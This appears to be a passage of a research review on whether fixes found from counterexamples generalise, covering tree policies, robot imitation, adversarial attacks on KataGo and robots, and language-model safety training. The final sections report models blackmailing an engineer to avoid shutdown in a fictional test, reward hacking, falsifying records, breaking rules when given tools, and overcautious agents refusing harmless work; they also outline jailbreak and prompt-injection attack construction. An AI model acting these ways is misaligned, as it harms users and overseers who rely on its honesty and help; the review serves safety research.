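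Their loop begins with fuzzing. They run the policy from 10,000 debugging states, favouring outcomes that lead towards failure when an action has several possible outcomes. Fault analysis then searches each failing run for the action at fault. It checks whether each state is safe, meaning that some policy could still guarantee safety from there. The fault is the action that can lead from a safe state to an unsafe one. Both steps come from *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, by Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues. Checking the states can be slow, and *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (2026) describes a faster method, which tries to prove the existing policy safe and changes it as little as possible whenever it reaches an unsafe state.

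To fix the faults, Cascioli and colleagues leave the trees' questions alone and change only the scores at the leaves. Let $\nu$ be the old scores and $\nu'$ the new ones, and let $L(s_i)$ be the leaves that the trees reach in state $s_i$, where the faulty action is $a_i$. They solve

$$\min_{\nu'}\ \lVert \nu' - \nu\rVert_1 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{l\in L(s_i)} \nu'_{l,a_i} \;<\; \max_{a\neq a_i} \sum_{l\in L(s_i)} \nu'_{l,a}\quad\text{for every fault } i$$

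They make the smallest total change to the scores such that, at every fault, some other action scores higher than the faulty one. The solver has to choose which action that is at each fault, so the problem is an integer program, which is harder to solve than a linear one.

A hypothetical car controlled by two trees shows how a fix can affect other states. The first tree checks whether the speed is above 7, and the second checks whether the gap to the car in front is below 5. At speed 9 and gap 3, the two leaves give accelerating a total score of 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7 and braking 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, so the car accelerates and later crashes. If the solver cuts the score for accelerating in the high-speed leaf by slightly more than 0.2, the car brakes. A car at speed 8 and gap 4 reaches the same two leaves, so it now brakes as well, although nobody tested that state. At speed 8 and gap 20, the second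 tree leads to a different leaf, which scores accelerating 0.5 and braking 0.1. The fix lowers the total for accelerating from 1.1 to about 0.9, but braking totals only 0.3, so the car still accelerates.

The solver could have cut the score in the small-gap leaf with a change of the same size. But when several faults share a leaf, one change there can fix them all, which takes less total change than fixing each separately. The smallest total change therefore tends to alter leaves that many known faults share, and presumably many unknown faults reach those leaves too.

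The constraint only requires a different action at each fault, and that action may not be safe. If the replacement is also a fault, a later round of fuzzing has to find it. Faults from earlier rounds stay on the list. On a finite task where a safe policy exists, the loop with a verifier eventually ends with one, given unlimited time. When several faults reach exactly the same leaves and together rule out every action, Cascioli and colleagues add a tree that separates those states. They needed this only on Beluga, an airport logistics task.

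After the loop, they tested the policy from 10,000 evaluation states drawn uniformly from the possible starting states, and they checked these for overlap with the debugging states. They counted a starting state as unsafe if any possible run from it fails. When they could not check every state reachable from a starting state, they sampled 100 runs instead.

### How much of the effect is real spread?

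As a comparison, Cascioli and colleagues took the same faults and fixed them with penalty trees. Each penalty tree recognises one exact state and gives the faulty action there such a low score that the policy never picks it. Nothing changes in any other state (or, on tasks with continuous states, outside a tiny box around it), so this is in effect a lookup table of corrections. Here are the shares of unsafe evaluation states on some of the tasks, with bracketed numbers to identify the versions of the truck task:

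| Task | Faults used | Before | After leaf changes | After penalty trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck, one-way (30, 20) | 11,349 | 100% | 1.2% | 95.3% |
| Truck, one-way, icy with parking (15, 10) | 27 | 99.6% | 0% | 28.7% |
| Truck, one-way, icy with parking (40, 25) | 209 | 54.4% | 44.8% | 54.4% |
| Follow Car | 2,224 | 22.4% | 0% | 22.4% |
| Bouncing Ball | 531 | 4.9% | 0% | 4.9% |

The full results cover 47 versions of the tasks. On nine of them, the loop ran out of time or memory. Five small ones had fewer than 10,000 starting states, so the debugging and evaluation states were the same, and on three others no policy can be safe. The remaining 30 had a held-out test and room for improvement. The share of unsafe states fell on all 30, to below 2% on 26 of them. The other four ended at 11% to 45%, and all are large versions of the icy truck task with parking.

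Penalty trees did surprisingly well in one row of the table, where only 27 corrections cut the unsafe share of 10,000 states not used for debugging from 99.6% to 28.7%. These corrections can't affect any other decision, so the improvement must come from the closed loop, in which thousands of starting states lead through the same few bad decisions. The leaf changes fixed the remaining 28.7%. On Follow Car, where the policy has to avoid hitting the vehicle in front, the state is continuous and two runs practically never pass through exactly the same point. More than 2,000 penalty trees made no difference there, so the whole improvement came from changing leaves that different states share.

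The comparison is somewhat unfair to penalty trees. Cascioli and colleagues collected the faults while running the loop with leaf changes, so every fault found after the first round came from a policy that leaf changes had already altered. A policy with penalty trees picks different replacement actions and makes different mistakes, which nobody searched for. Penalty trees might have done much better with their own loop on the truck tasks, where different runs often reach the same states. I doubt that a separate loop would have helped on Follow Car, because it has endlessly many states to correct one at a time.

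When Cascioli and colleagues repeated the leaf changes with only part of the fault list, the policies were less safe on average, and their safety improved as the share of faults increased. So even a fix that generalises well benefits from more counterexamples.

### When the fix spreads too far or not far enough

Spreading can also make the policy worse at reaching its goal. The clearest example is Blocksworld, where the policy must rearrange stacks of blocks without putting too many on the table. On one version, leaf changes reduced the unsafe states from 1.3% to zero, but the share of runs that reached the goal fell from 91.8% to 37.3%. Cascioli and colleagues report that the policy had started to cycle through the same states.

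On the other version the search found a single fault. One penalty tree removed all the unsafe states, and the policy still reached its goal in 92.8% of runs. The leaf changes also removed them all but lowered goal-reaching to 77.7%. Here the spread did only harm, since there was nothing else to fix. (Both versions are among the small tasks that reuse the debugging states.)

On most tasks goal-reaching stayed the same or improved, and on the first truck task in the table it rose from 0% to 98.8%. But some policies never reached their goal before refinement, so their goal-reaching could not get worse. On a two-way truck task the unsafe share fell from 80.9% to 0.3%, while the policy reached its goal in 0% of runs both before and after. Avoiding failure is much easier for a truck that never reaches its goal, so I wouldn't put much weight on these cases as evidence that policies can be made safer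 without reducing goal-reaching.

On another truck task, a two-way icy road, the loop without a verifier left 45.9% of the held-out evaluation states unsafe. Adding a verifier, which supplied failing runs that fuzzing had missed, reduced this to zero. Fuzzing samples only some of the possible outcomes, while the evaluation counts a starting state as unsafe even if only an unlikely series of slips leads to failure. On most tasks the verifier made no difference to the unsafe share, but distinguishing those tasks from this one required testing on held-out states.

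### New conditions: a test from robot imitation

The evaluation states in the tree experiment came from the same set as the debugging states, and the rules of each task did not change. Real deployments often differ from the test setting in ways nobody listed. *It's Not Just More Demos* (D'urso, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests whether fixes carry over to such differences, but it uses imitation learning, in which policies copy an expert's demonstrations and never learn from rewards. The study defines failure as not completing the task and uses no safety specification. All its results come from simulation.

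One policy passes a cube between two robot arms and the other stacks one cube on another, both guided by camera images. In a clean scene, they succeed in 96% and 90% of attempts, respectively. D'urso and colleagues altered the scene in 22 ways that don't change the correct action, with new table colours, different lighting, irrelevant objects and a cloth under the cubes. Average success fell to 30% for the first policy and 32% for the second.

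To choose examples for the repair, they show the policy the same moment with and without the disturbance and measure how much its action changes. Conditions that change the action more also tend to cause more failures (rank correlations of 0.88 and 0.95). They pick 20 or 30 examples that cover different kinds of change, pair each with the expert's original action, and fine-tune the policy on these and the clean demonstrations.

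For the held-out test they used new colours, shadow angles, and shapes and positions of objects, none of which had played any part in the repair. Success on cube transfer was 96% under the original disturbances and 57% under the held-out ones. On stacking it was 76% and 48%. The gap looks like poor generalisation, but the held-out conditions were harder from the start, and the unrepaired policies succeeded there in only 2% and 4% of attempts. It is fairer to ask what proportion of the failures each repair removed:

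| Repair | Transfer, original conditions | Transfer, held-out | Stacking, original conditions | Stacking, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 or 30 random examples | 37% | 9% | 41% | 40% |
| 20 or 30 selected examples | 94% | 56% | 65% | 46% |
| 500 random examples | 100% | 90% | 84% | 55% |

These are net figures, calculated from the average success rates, so any new failures count against the repair. Selection clearly helped on cube transfer, even under the held-out conditions. On stacking, it removed 24 percentage points more of the failures than random choice under the original conditions but only 6 points more under the held-out ones, so most of its advantage there was specific to the disturbances the examples were selected from. Using 500 random examples worked best in every case. The results are averages over three training runs, and D'urso and colleagues don't claim statistical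 significance, so the 6-point difference could easily be noise.

They also tried using all 30 stacking examples on one kind of disturbance, as an engineer might after noticing that the robot fails whenever there are stray objects on the table. The repaired policy succeeded more often under that kind of disturbance, and sometimes under a related one. But whichever kind they chose, the policy still failed every time under at least one of the other conditions.

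## When does refinement create new failures?

When a refined policy fails, the refinement may have caused the failure, or it may have left an existing failure unfixed. A policy that memorises the counterexamples responds correctly to them but learns little else. A policy that forgets can no longer do things it used to do well, because its new training data contained too many failures and too little ordinary experience. In displacement, the fix works in the situations the search covers, but the policy fails in others.

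### Telling the processes apart

Rerunning the counterexamples can't distinguish these processes, since the policy passes in all three cases. The other tests give different patterns:

| Test of the refined policy | Memorising | Forgetting | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples used | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Unused failures from the same search | Mostly unsafe | Mostly safe | Mostly safe |
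| States where the old policy was safe | Mostly safe | Often unsafe | Mostly safe |
| New search aimed at the refined policy | Finds failures | Finds failures | Finds failures |

A real refinement can show several of these patterns at once. Displacement is the hardest to notice, because only a new search reveals it.

If the new search finds a failure, the tester can replay the same case on the old policy. If the old policy handles the case safely, refinement created the failure. If the old policy also fails, the weakness existed before refinement and the first search missed it.

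Two-player games suit these tests well because each new search only requires training a new opponent. Once the policy is frozen, it becomes part of the opponent's environment, and the opponent can learn to beat it by ordinary reinforcement learning. An opponent that wins reliably is a counterexample, provided a competent player could have beaten that opponent.

### Robot contests

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) attacked policies that control simulated humanoid robots. In one contest, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. Both had learned by playing against old versions of each other for at least 680 million steps. Gleave and colleagues froze the runner and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million steps. The new blocker never learned to stand up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions and won 86% of the time, compared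 with 47% for the normal blocker. When they hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of the time, so the sight of the blocker must have made the runner fall.

Further training the runner against the attacker alone cut the attacker's win rate from 87% to around 10%, but the runner forgot how to play against the normal blocker. Training against one of the two opponents, picked at random each round, gave similar protection with much less forgetting, though the normal blocker's win rate still rose from 48% to 57%.

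Gleave and colleagues trained new blockers against the two refined runners, and these blockers won at least as often as the first attacker had before refinement. They used a different method, lying flat and tripping the runner. But they also beat the original runner, so refinement hadn't created this weakness. The runner also lost to the normal blocker more often after refinement than before, which is better evidence of new failures.

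### Superhuman Go programs

These robots were not especially capable, so a better policy might have been harder to attack. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Search is measured in visits, and recent versions need only about 64 per move to play at a superhuman level.

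Wang and colleagues' first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. They fixed this with a hard-coded rule that prevents KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result. The attacker then lost all 1,000 games it played.

Repeating the attack on the fixed version of KataGo produced a completely different strategy. The new attacker gets KataGo to surround a small group of the attacker's stones with a ring, then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically rates its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. A human player would capture the small group first. The attacker loses to amateurs at ordinary Go.

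KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its practice games, 0.08% at first, from positions in which this cyclic attack was under way. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, followed the attacks and fixes that came next and added two fixes of their own. First, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo against it, for nine rounds. They also replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

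The table gives the attackers' win rates after each fix, with KataGo's visits per move in brackets.

| Fix | Attacker known before the fix | Attackers trained afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Rule against early passing | 0% (no search) | 96% (4,096) |
| Cyclic positions, to May 2023 | 0 of 50 games (32) | 47% (4,096) |
| Cyclic positions, to December 2023 | 0% | 65% (4,096); 91% (512) |
| Positions from those two attackers, to May 2024 | 3% (4,096); 0% (512) | 75% (4,096); 56% (65,536) |
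| Nine rounds of attack and defence | about 3% (300) | 59% (4,096); 42% (65,536) |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% (512) | 78% (65,536) |

Anyone who tested only against the known attackers would have called every one of these fixes a success. The later attackers were also fairly cheap. Those that beat the retrained convolutional networks had used between 5% and 26% of the computation that went into the network they beat. (The transformer's attacker used more than its target, but only because Tseng and colleagues had trained the transformer so briefly.)

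The nine-round defence made KataGo harder to attack when it searched deeply. Tseng and colleagues trained two more attackers without access to the intermediate versions. These won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% and 5% at 4,096, and their progress stalled. Deep search was not a complete defence, since the attacker from the ninth round still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits, despite never having trained against more than 512.

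The later paper *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that *ResTNet*, a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers, cut the cyclic attacker's average success from 70% to 24%. This result is weaker than it looks, because the attacker already existed and the paper leaves other adversarial strategies to future work. The pure transformer in the table did even better against an existing attacker, but then lost 78% of its games to a new one.

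### Were these failures new?

Nearly all the new attackers used a version of the ring, differing mainly in the shape, size and position of the small group inside it. These differences hardly matter to a human, since the same reply defeats them all. The refined networks seem to have learned a separate defence against each variation.

This makes it hard to distinguish clearly between memorising and displacement. The refined networks won new games against the known attackers that included positions they had not seen before, so they had not just memorised positions. But they lost once the attacker's play changed slightly. Their generalisation would therefore look good in a test that holds out games but very limited in one that holds out attackers.

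Replaying the attacks against older networks suggests that refinement created few of these weaknesses. When Wang and colleagues removed the rule against early passing and reran the cyclic attacker, it won 97% of games at 4,096 visits, so the rule had not created the weakness. In the nine-round experiment, each attacker could also beat the earlier versions of KataGo.

The replay test can mislead. One of the attackers that Tseng and colleagues trained against the December 2023 network gets KataGo to give away two stones for nothing, without using a ring, in a position where the rule against repeating the board then stops KataGo from taking a stone back. This attacker did poorly against older networks, which suggested that the weakness was recent. KataGo's developer then tested the older networks on positions from the attacker's games and found that they misjudged those positions too. The attacker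 had learned to steer one particular network into such positions, and the same approach didn't lead other networks with the same weakness into them. A tester should therefore replay the critical positions as well as the attacker.

Forgetting created failures in Go. After nine rounds of refinement, the network lost 66% of its games against the original network when both used the same amount of search.

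### Mixing in ordinary experience

The usual remedy for forgetting is to mix ordinary experience into the training data, as Gleave and colleagues did with their two opponents, but the right proportion is hard to choose. Tseng and colleagues tried ten mixtures before their nine rounds, from 25% to 99% ordinary self-play data, and chose 90%. At 80% or less, KataGo often became much weaker against a frozen copy of itself, and at 95% or more it learned the defence more slowly.

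KataGo learns from both sides' moves in a self-play game but only from its own moves in a game against an attacker. Self-play therefore made up 82% of the games but about 90% of the training data (2 × 82 / (2 × 82 + 18)).

The refined network was still weaker than the original. A mixture that seems harmless in one short trial may become harmful over nine rounds. Tseng and colleagues had also switched off several of KataGo's usual self-play features to keep the code simple, so the games against attackers may not explain all of the loss of strength. By contrast, at most a few tenths of a percent of the games in the official KataGo training started from attack positions. The official network kept getting stronger at ordinary Go and still learned to beat the known attackers.

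Mixing opponents during training does not prevent new failures from replacing old ones. The runner trained against both opponents kept most of its ordinary ability but was just as easy to beat with a new strategy.

### Staying close to the old policy

Forgetting is also less likely if training penalises distance from the old policy. Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, describe such a method for driving, developed by Kuutti and colleagues. It starts with a policy that imitates normal driving, trains it against several cars that try to cause collisions, and penalises it for departing from its original behaviour. Without the penalty, the policy might learn to treat every other driver as hostile and drive badly in normal traffic.

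The best evidence for this remedy comes from the collision-avoidance network discussed earlier, where fine-tuning with the penalty broke far fewer correct outputs than ordinary fine-tuning. The improvement can't be attributed to the penalty alone, because that version also stopped early and changed only one layer. In Go, a smaller step size had a similar effect. Tseng and colleagues found that KataGo's default learning rate caused a large initial drop in strength, so they divided it by ten.

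Like a local patch, a penalty limits how much refinement can fix as well as how much it can break. It therefore suits a policy with a few isolated failures better than one with a general blind spot, such as KataGo's misjudgement of rings of stones.

### Memorising, in image classifiers and video games

Machine learning researchers studied memorising in simpler settings before anyone attacked KataGo. In adversarial training, an image classifier learns from pictures that an attack has altered slightly to cause mistakes. Training minimises the loss under the worst alteration the attack can find:

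$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\delta\in\Delta} \ell\left(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\right)$$

Here $x_i$ is a training picture with the correct label $y_i$, $\delta$ is a change to its pixels, and $\Delta$ is the set of permitted changes. The attack searches for a new $\delta$ at every step, so the classifier never trains on a fixed list of altered pictures.

Adversarial training, which trains a classifier on attacked pictures, can still overfit. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) measured the error rate on attacked pictures that the classifier had not trained on. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, this error fell to 43.2% and then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while performance on attacked training pictures kept improving. On the much larger ImageNet, it rose from a low of 62.7% to 85.5%. Ordinary training on unaltered pictures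 rarely has this problem, which is why many researchers had been running adversarial training for as long as they could.

Refinement carries the same risk, because a developer who watches only the failures used for training will see steady progress while the policy gets worse on the others. The remedy is to keep some failures out of training, test the policy on them as it trains, and stop when its performance on them no longer improves. Rice and colleagues found that early stopping alone matched the gains from nearly all newer training algorithms. Other standard remedies did no better, though adding unlabelled images sometimes helped further.

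Their comparison was a little too favourable because they used the test images to choose when to stop. Failures used to decide when to stop refining have influenced the policy, so they can't also serve as held-out states. A developer needs one set for deciding when to stop and another for the final test.

Later work examines whether the attacker contributes to overfitting. *Keep on Going* (2025), which trains walking robots, argues that an attacker whose reward is the opposite of the policy's can stop improving, and that the policy then overfits to it. The paper instead rewards the attacker for causing safety failures. In *GPT-Red* (2026), attackers that kept learning tried to slip malicious instructions past language models, and the models' robustness on held-out tests rose almost continuously. Neither result explains what Rice and colleagues saw, since their attack was a fixed procedure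 that didn't learn, but both suggest that overfitting depends on how varied the training attacks are.

A policy may need to train on thousands of different levels of a video game before it generalises to new ones. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 games that generate new levels automatically. They trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels and tested them on unseen ones. Agents overfitted strongly to small training sets in almost every game, and some needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance. In an earlier experiment with one of these games, reported in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), agents still overfitted noticeably with 16,000 training levels.

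Cobbe and colleagues also trained agents on a single fixed sequence of levels. The agents became competent at the first several levels, but changing the order at test time showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general. Larger networks generalised better, but *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) still reports significant generalisation gaps in all 16 games for standard algorithms trained on the usual 200 or 500 levels.

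By comparison, the searches for control policies described earlier found only about 40 to 170 counterexamples. Refinement may not need thousands, because a refined policy can already do most of its task, while Procgen agents start from nothing and must learn to interpret images. The Procgen figures apply more directly to a policy trained on counterexamples alone, like the one that did badly on the walking robot.

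### A growing pool of opponents

Addressing displacement requires opponents that the policy hasn't met, and more of them than one search would find. Czempin and Gleave tested this idea in two small games. They trained each agent against a pool of opponents that started from different random settings, then froze the agent and trained new attackers against it. The agents learned this way from scratch, so the results apply to refinement only indirectly.

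In Laser Tag, where two players on a grid try to hit each other with a beam, attackers needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to beat an agent that had trained for 25 million by self-play. Training the agent against a pool of 20 to 80 opponents raised the number of steps attackers needed, although the results were noisy. In the other game, new attackers no longer did better than a normal opponent once the agent had trained against a pool, and having more than two opponents in the pool made no significant difference. Every opponent trains for as long as the agent does, so a pool of 80 takes 81 times the training steps of a single agent.

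The nine rounds in Go also built up a pool, partly by accident, because the training data retained all the games from earlier rounds. Tseng and colleagues think this helps explain why the final network could still beat every earlier attacker. Finding new attackers used 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them. Since the attackers were so similar, the pool may have been much less varied than one would expect from nine attackers.

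Larger collections of opponents have helped elsewhere but have not removed the problem. *Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms To Foundation Models* (2026) reports that two such methods made agents for the fighting game *Street Fighter* harder for a newly trained opponent to exploit. Human players could still beat them fairly consistently by defending and using well-timed low kicks. *DiffFP* (2025) notes that returns diminish as the collections grow, and that a limited budget leaves many of the opponents undertrained.

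The most encouraging result comes from the bluffing game Liar's Poker. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes an agent that learned without a pool of opponents, through a form of self-play designed to approach an equilibrium, a strategy that no opponent can exploit. New opponents trained to beat the agent won about 1.0 units per round against an early version and about 0.25 against later ones. The later versions were therefore still exploitable, and a stronger training method might have produced opponents that won more.

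### Attackers that are too weak or too strong

All this evidence depends on how good the new attackers are. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tested six defences against 432 attackers, each trained with different settings, and found that the settings that worked best against one defence often failed against another. If a developer reuses the settings that beat the old policy, the attack may fail only because those settings don't suit the new policy, which would make the fix look better than it is. Developers therefore have to retune the attacker after every refinement, though few will want to pay for it.

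An attacker can also lower a policy's reward without exposing a weakness in it. In Go, one player's loss is the other's gain, so an attacker can't win by playing badly on purpose, but in games without this property it can succeed that way. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) gives an example in which two agents earn rewards by collecting coins. An ordinary attacker reduced every policy's reward to zero by refusing to collect any coins itself, which revealed none of the policies' weaknesses. The paper's own method allows only attackers whose behaviour also makes sense for them, and these still found real faults.

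Driving has the same problem, because another car can always cause a crash if its driver is willing to crash. Kuutti and colleagues therefore counted only collisions that the policy could have prevented, and their attackers still found many weaknesses in the policies that imitated normal driving.

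## Do fixes to language models carry over to new prompts and tasks?

A language model trained by reinforcement learning is a policy, just as a program trained that way to land a spacecraft or play Go is. Its state is the conversation so far, including the results of any tools it has used, such as web searches or commands run on a computer. Its action is the next output, which may be a reply or another tool call. The reward often comes from a second network, the reward model, which is trained on people's choices between pairs of replies to score new ones.

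For a language model, a counterexample is a prompt or task on which the model misbehaves. Models usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce nine safe replies and then a harmful one, and most studies report rates of misbehaviour over many prompts. Developers also often fix language models with supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning, training the model to imitate good example replies. It is just as uncertain how far these fixes carry over to new prompts and tasks.

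An agent that works through a task with tools runs in a closed loop, because each tool call changes what the model sees next. There is effectively no such loop when a model answers one question and stops, so training on single answers never exposes the model to the states an agent reaches twenty steps into a task.

Suppose a model helps a user who claims to be a doctor forge a medical certificate, and its developer fixes this. The easiest test of the fix is a rewording of the same request. A harder test is a new prompt that could lead to the same fault, such as one where a user who claims to be a bank clerk asks for a forged reference. A different kind of task is harder still. For example, a model using tools to manage a company's records might falsify an entry, unprompted, to meet its target. A fix could easily work on the reworded request without stopping the model from falsifying records.

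### New prompts with the same fault

Reinforcement learning can't remove a harmful reply that the reward model scores highly, because training would reinforce it. In *ARES*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) therefore repair the reward model before the policy. An attacking model builds each prompt from a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic, such as presenting a harmful request as teaching material, and writes one harmful and one safe reply to it. Liang and colleagues check whether the policy answers the prompt harmfully and whether the reward model scores the harmful reply too highly. They retrain the reward model on the cases it misjudged, then use it to retrain the policy on the prompts the policy answered harmfully. To limit forgetting, they mix in ordinary helpfulness data and harmless requests that sound dangerous.

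They tested a small model, with 1.7 billion parameters, on four collections of harmful prompts. The table shows the share of replies that another language model judged completely safe. For comparison, the middle column gives results for the same two-stage repair using a general safety dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, instead of the failures found in this model.

| Test prompts | Before | General safety data | ARES |
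|---|---|---|---|
| RedTeam | 28% | 67% | 96% |
| StrongReject | 79% | 94% | 97% |
| HarmBench | 75% | 88% | 95% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 74% | 82% | 96% |

On HarmBench, unsafe replies fell from 25% to 5%, so the fix removed about 80% of the failures on prompts that the attacking model hadn't written. ARES used 4,000 samples, fewer than the 10,800 in the general dataset, yet it did better even on the test prompts that share that dataset's name.

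Repairing the reward model as well as the policy seems to have helped. When Liang and colleagues repaired only the policy, using 3,000 successful attack prompts, it scored 86% on HarmBench. The full method scored 91% with 2,000 samples.

Liang and colleagues then attacked the repaired model, and the share of attacks that exposed a weakness fell from 63.5% to 4.3%. These were the same kind of attack as before, so the result shows only that the fix covers new combinations of familiar topics, personas and tactics, which is closer to rewording than to a new kind of task. The Go programs in the previous section also did well against familiar attackers. Liang and colleagues limit their claims to single text exchanges and leave tool use to future work.

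A fix can also improve the average while barely helping one group of cases. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) describes an agent trained by reinforcement learning over whole conversations to interview simulated patients. It tests the agent on held-out scenarios, after removing any that duplicated the training data. Violations involving contraindications fell from 6.2% to 0.8%. But in 33 of 256 adversarial scenarios, the agent failed to escalate a patient who urgently needed help, most notably when the patient hid the crisis behind ordinary physical complaints.

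### Training against one test or several

How well a fix carries over to new prompts and tasks depends heavily on how many different tests it has to satisfy. The best evidence comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), whose blog version is titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. In this study, AI agents invented training methods to fix ten kinds of failure in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The failures included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in the data it is processing.

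For most failures the agents tried to improve three to five benchmarks at once, without seeing the test questions. Chen and colleagues measured the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved on each benchmark $b$:

$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The overall score is the geometric mean of the shares closed on each benchmark, so it is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. Two of the three researchers work at Anthropic or held a fellowship there.

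A further benchmark, which the agents never saw, tested the same underlying fault in a new setting. For prompt injection, the setting changed from text exercises to an agent with tools. The top-ranked method beat the untrained model on this benchmark for all ten failures. Chen and colleagues then used the same benchmark to choose which leading methods to study further. They tested these separately with Petri, a tool in which one model writes new scenarios and converses with the model under test. The chosen methods did better than no training on almost every failure, in conversations of one, three and five turns.

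The agents did much worse when they had only one benchmark to improve. On prompt injection, their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but −11.9% and 2.0% on two others that test the same fault. Chen and colleagues repeated this with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. They set up three teams of agents, each working on a different benchmark:

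| Benchmark the team worked on | Gap closed there (median agent) | Average change on unseen benchmarks (0–1 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 69.3% | within 0.03 of zero |
| JailbreakBench | 24.2% | within 0.03 of zero |
| StrongREJECT | 79.2% | within 0.03 of zero |

So a fix that does very well on its own benchmark can still fail on new prompts with the same fault. Similarly, the refined Go networks had a separate defence against each variation of the ring attack.

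Higher benchmark scores also seemed to stop helping at some point. Petri rates misbehaviour from 1 to 10, and the untrained model scored 7.5 on deception. A method from the bottom of the agents' ranking raised this to 8.1, while a middling method lowered it to 5.4 and the winner lowered it to 5.7. On prompt injection, the middling method lowered the score from 8.7 to 2.5 and the winner lowered it to 2.1. Chen and colleagues tested only four methods per failure, so they can't say whether the gains level off.

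In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Training on this data closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model after full safety training. But the search in this experiment optimised the Petri score directly, so the 65% measures performance on the training target and provides little evidence about generalisation.

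Training a model on one kind of harmful request sometimes makes it safer on others. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model that had been trained to be helpful but not to be safe. They used 500 ordinary requests and 500 good replies to harmful requests, which were either all about harassment or all about illegal acts. They removed examples that overlapped with another category, such as weapons. The model became safer on a broad benchmark and in the categories they had removed.

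This result probably differs from Chen and colleagues' because the models had different starting points. A model that has never learned to refuse can improve a lot in every category by learning to decline openly harmful requests. The models that Chen and colleagues fixed were already instruction-tuned, and many of their remaining jailbreak failures depended on how the request was disguised. As a further explanation, Del Pinal and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning brings out a whole character that the model learned to imitate from its original training text. They wrote the good replies according to four different sets of ethical principles. The set that worked best when training covered all categories was not always the one that carried over best from a single category.

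### Refusing more

A model can appear to generalise well because it refuses more requests of every kind, so Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made models refuse too many harmless requests. On HarmBench, the rejected methods closed 80.1% of the gap and the accepted ones 28.6%. One rejected model complied with only 6% of harmless requests; the required minimum was 58%. In a larger experiment on ten kinds of harm at once in a 32-billion-parameter model, the best accepted method scored 21.6 and the best rejected one 48.0. Excessive refusal was a reason for 69 of the 73 rejections.

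Liang and colleagues found the same trade-off when they left out the harmless requests that sound dangerous. The safety score on StrongReject rose from 97% to 99%, but wrongful refusals rose from 10% to 19%.

The loss in performance on ordinary tasks can be much larger for agents. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) tests a 4-billion-parameter model after AgentAlign, a form of safety fine-tuning for agents. The model's success on tasks that require several correct tool calls fell from 64% to 17%, because it had learned to refuse or avoid using tools. AgentAlign's developers had reported very little loss, but they had measured it on an easier set of harmless tasks. The truck policy that avoided accidents but never reached its goal failed in the same way, and a developer needs to test on demanding ordinary tasks to notice this kind of failure.

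Even such tests can miss smaller losses. The methods Chen and colleagues chose lowered instruction-following scores for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Their check did not flag these drops because, with 200 test prompts, it could only detect drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

### From conversations to tasks with tools

Fixes have most clearly failed to carry over when the kind of task changes. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic reported on misalignment arising from reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit flaws in how its training tasks are scored. After safety training on chat-like prompts, the model behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved in agentic tasks.

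Access to tools may itself affect whether a model follows its rules. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) compares models on identical prompts and rules, with and without tools. Models that followed the rules in text broke them when they could act. The paper also criticises safety tests that count only the harm done, because these miss an agent that repeatedly attempts forbidden actions but is blocked.

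In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigate a similar failure in Anthropic's own models. In a fictional test, Claude 4 sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers attributed this mainly to a gap in the safety training, nearly all of which had consisted of conversations without tools. One remedy was to add tool descriptions to the existing training conversations and vary the accompanying instructions. The users' requests stayed the same and the tools were never useful, but the models still improved somewhat faster on the agentic tests. Some of the failure to generalise from chat to agentic tasks therefore seems to come from superficial features of the prompt, which are easy to vary.

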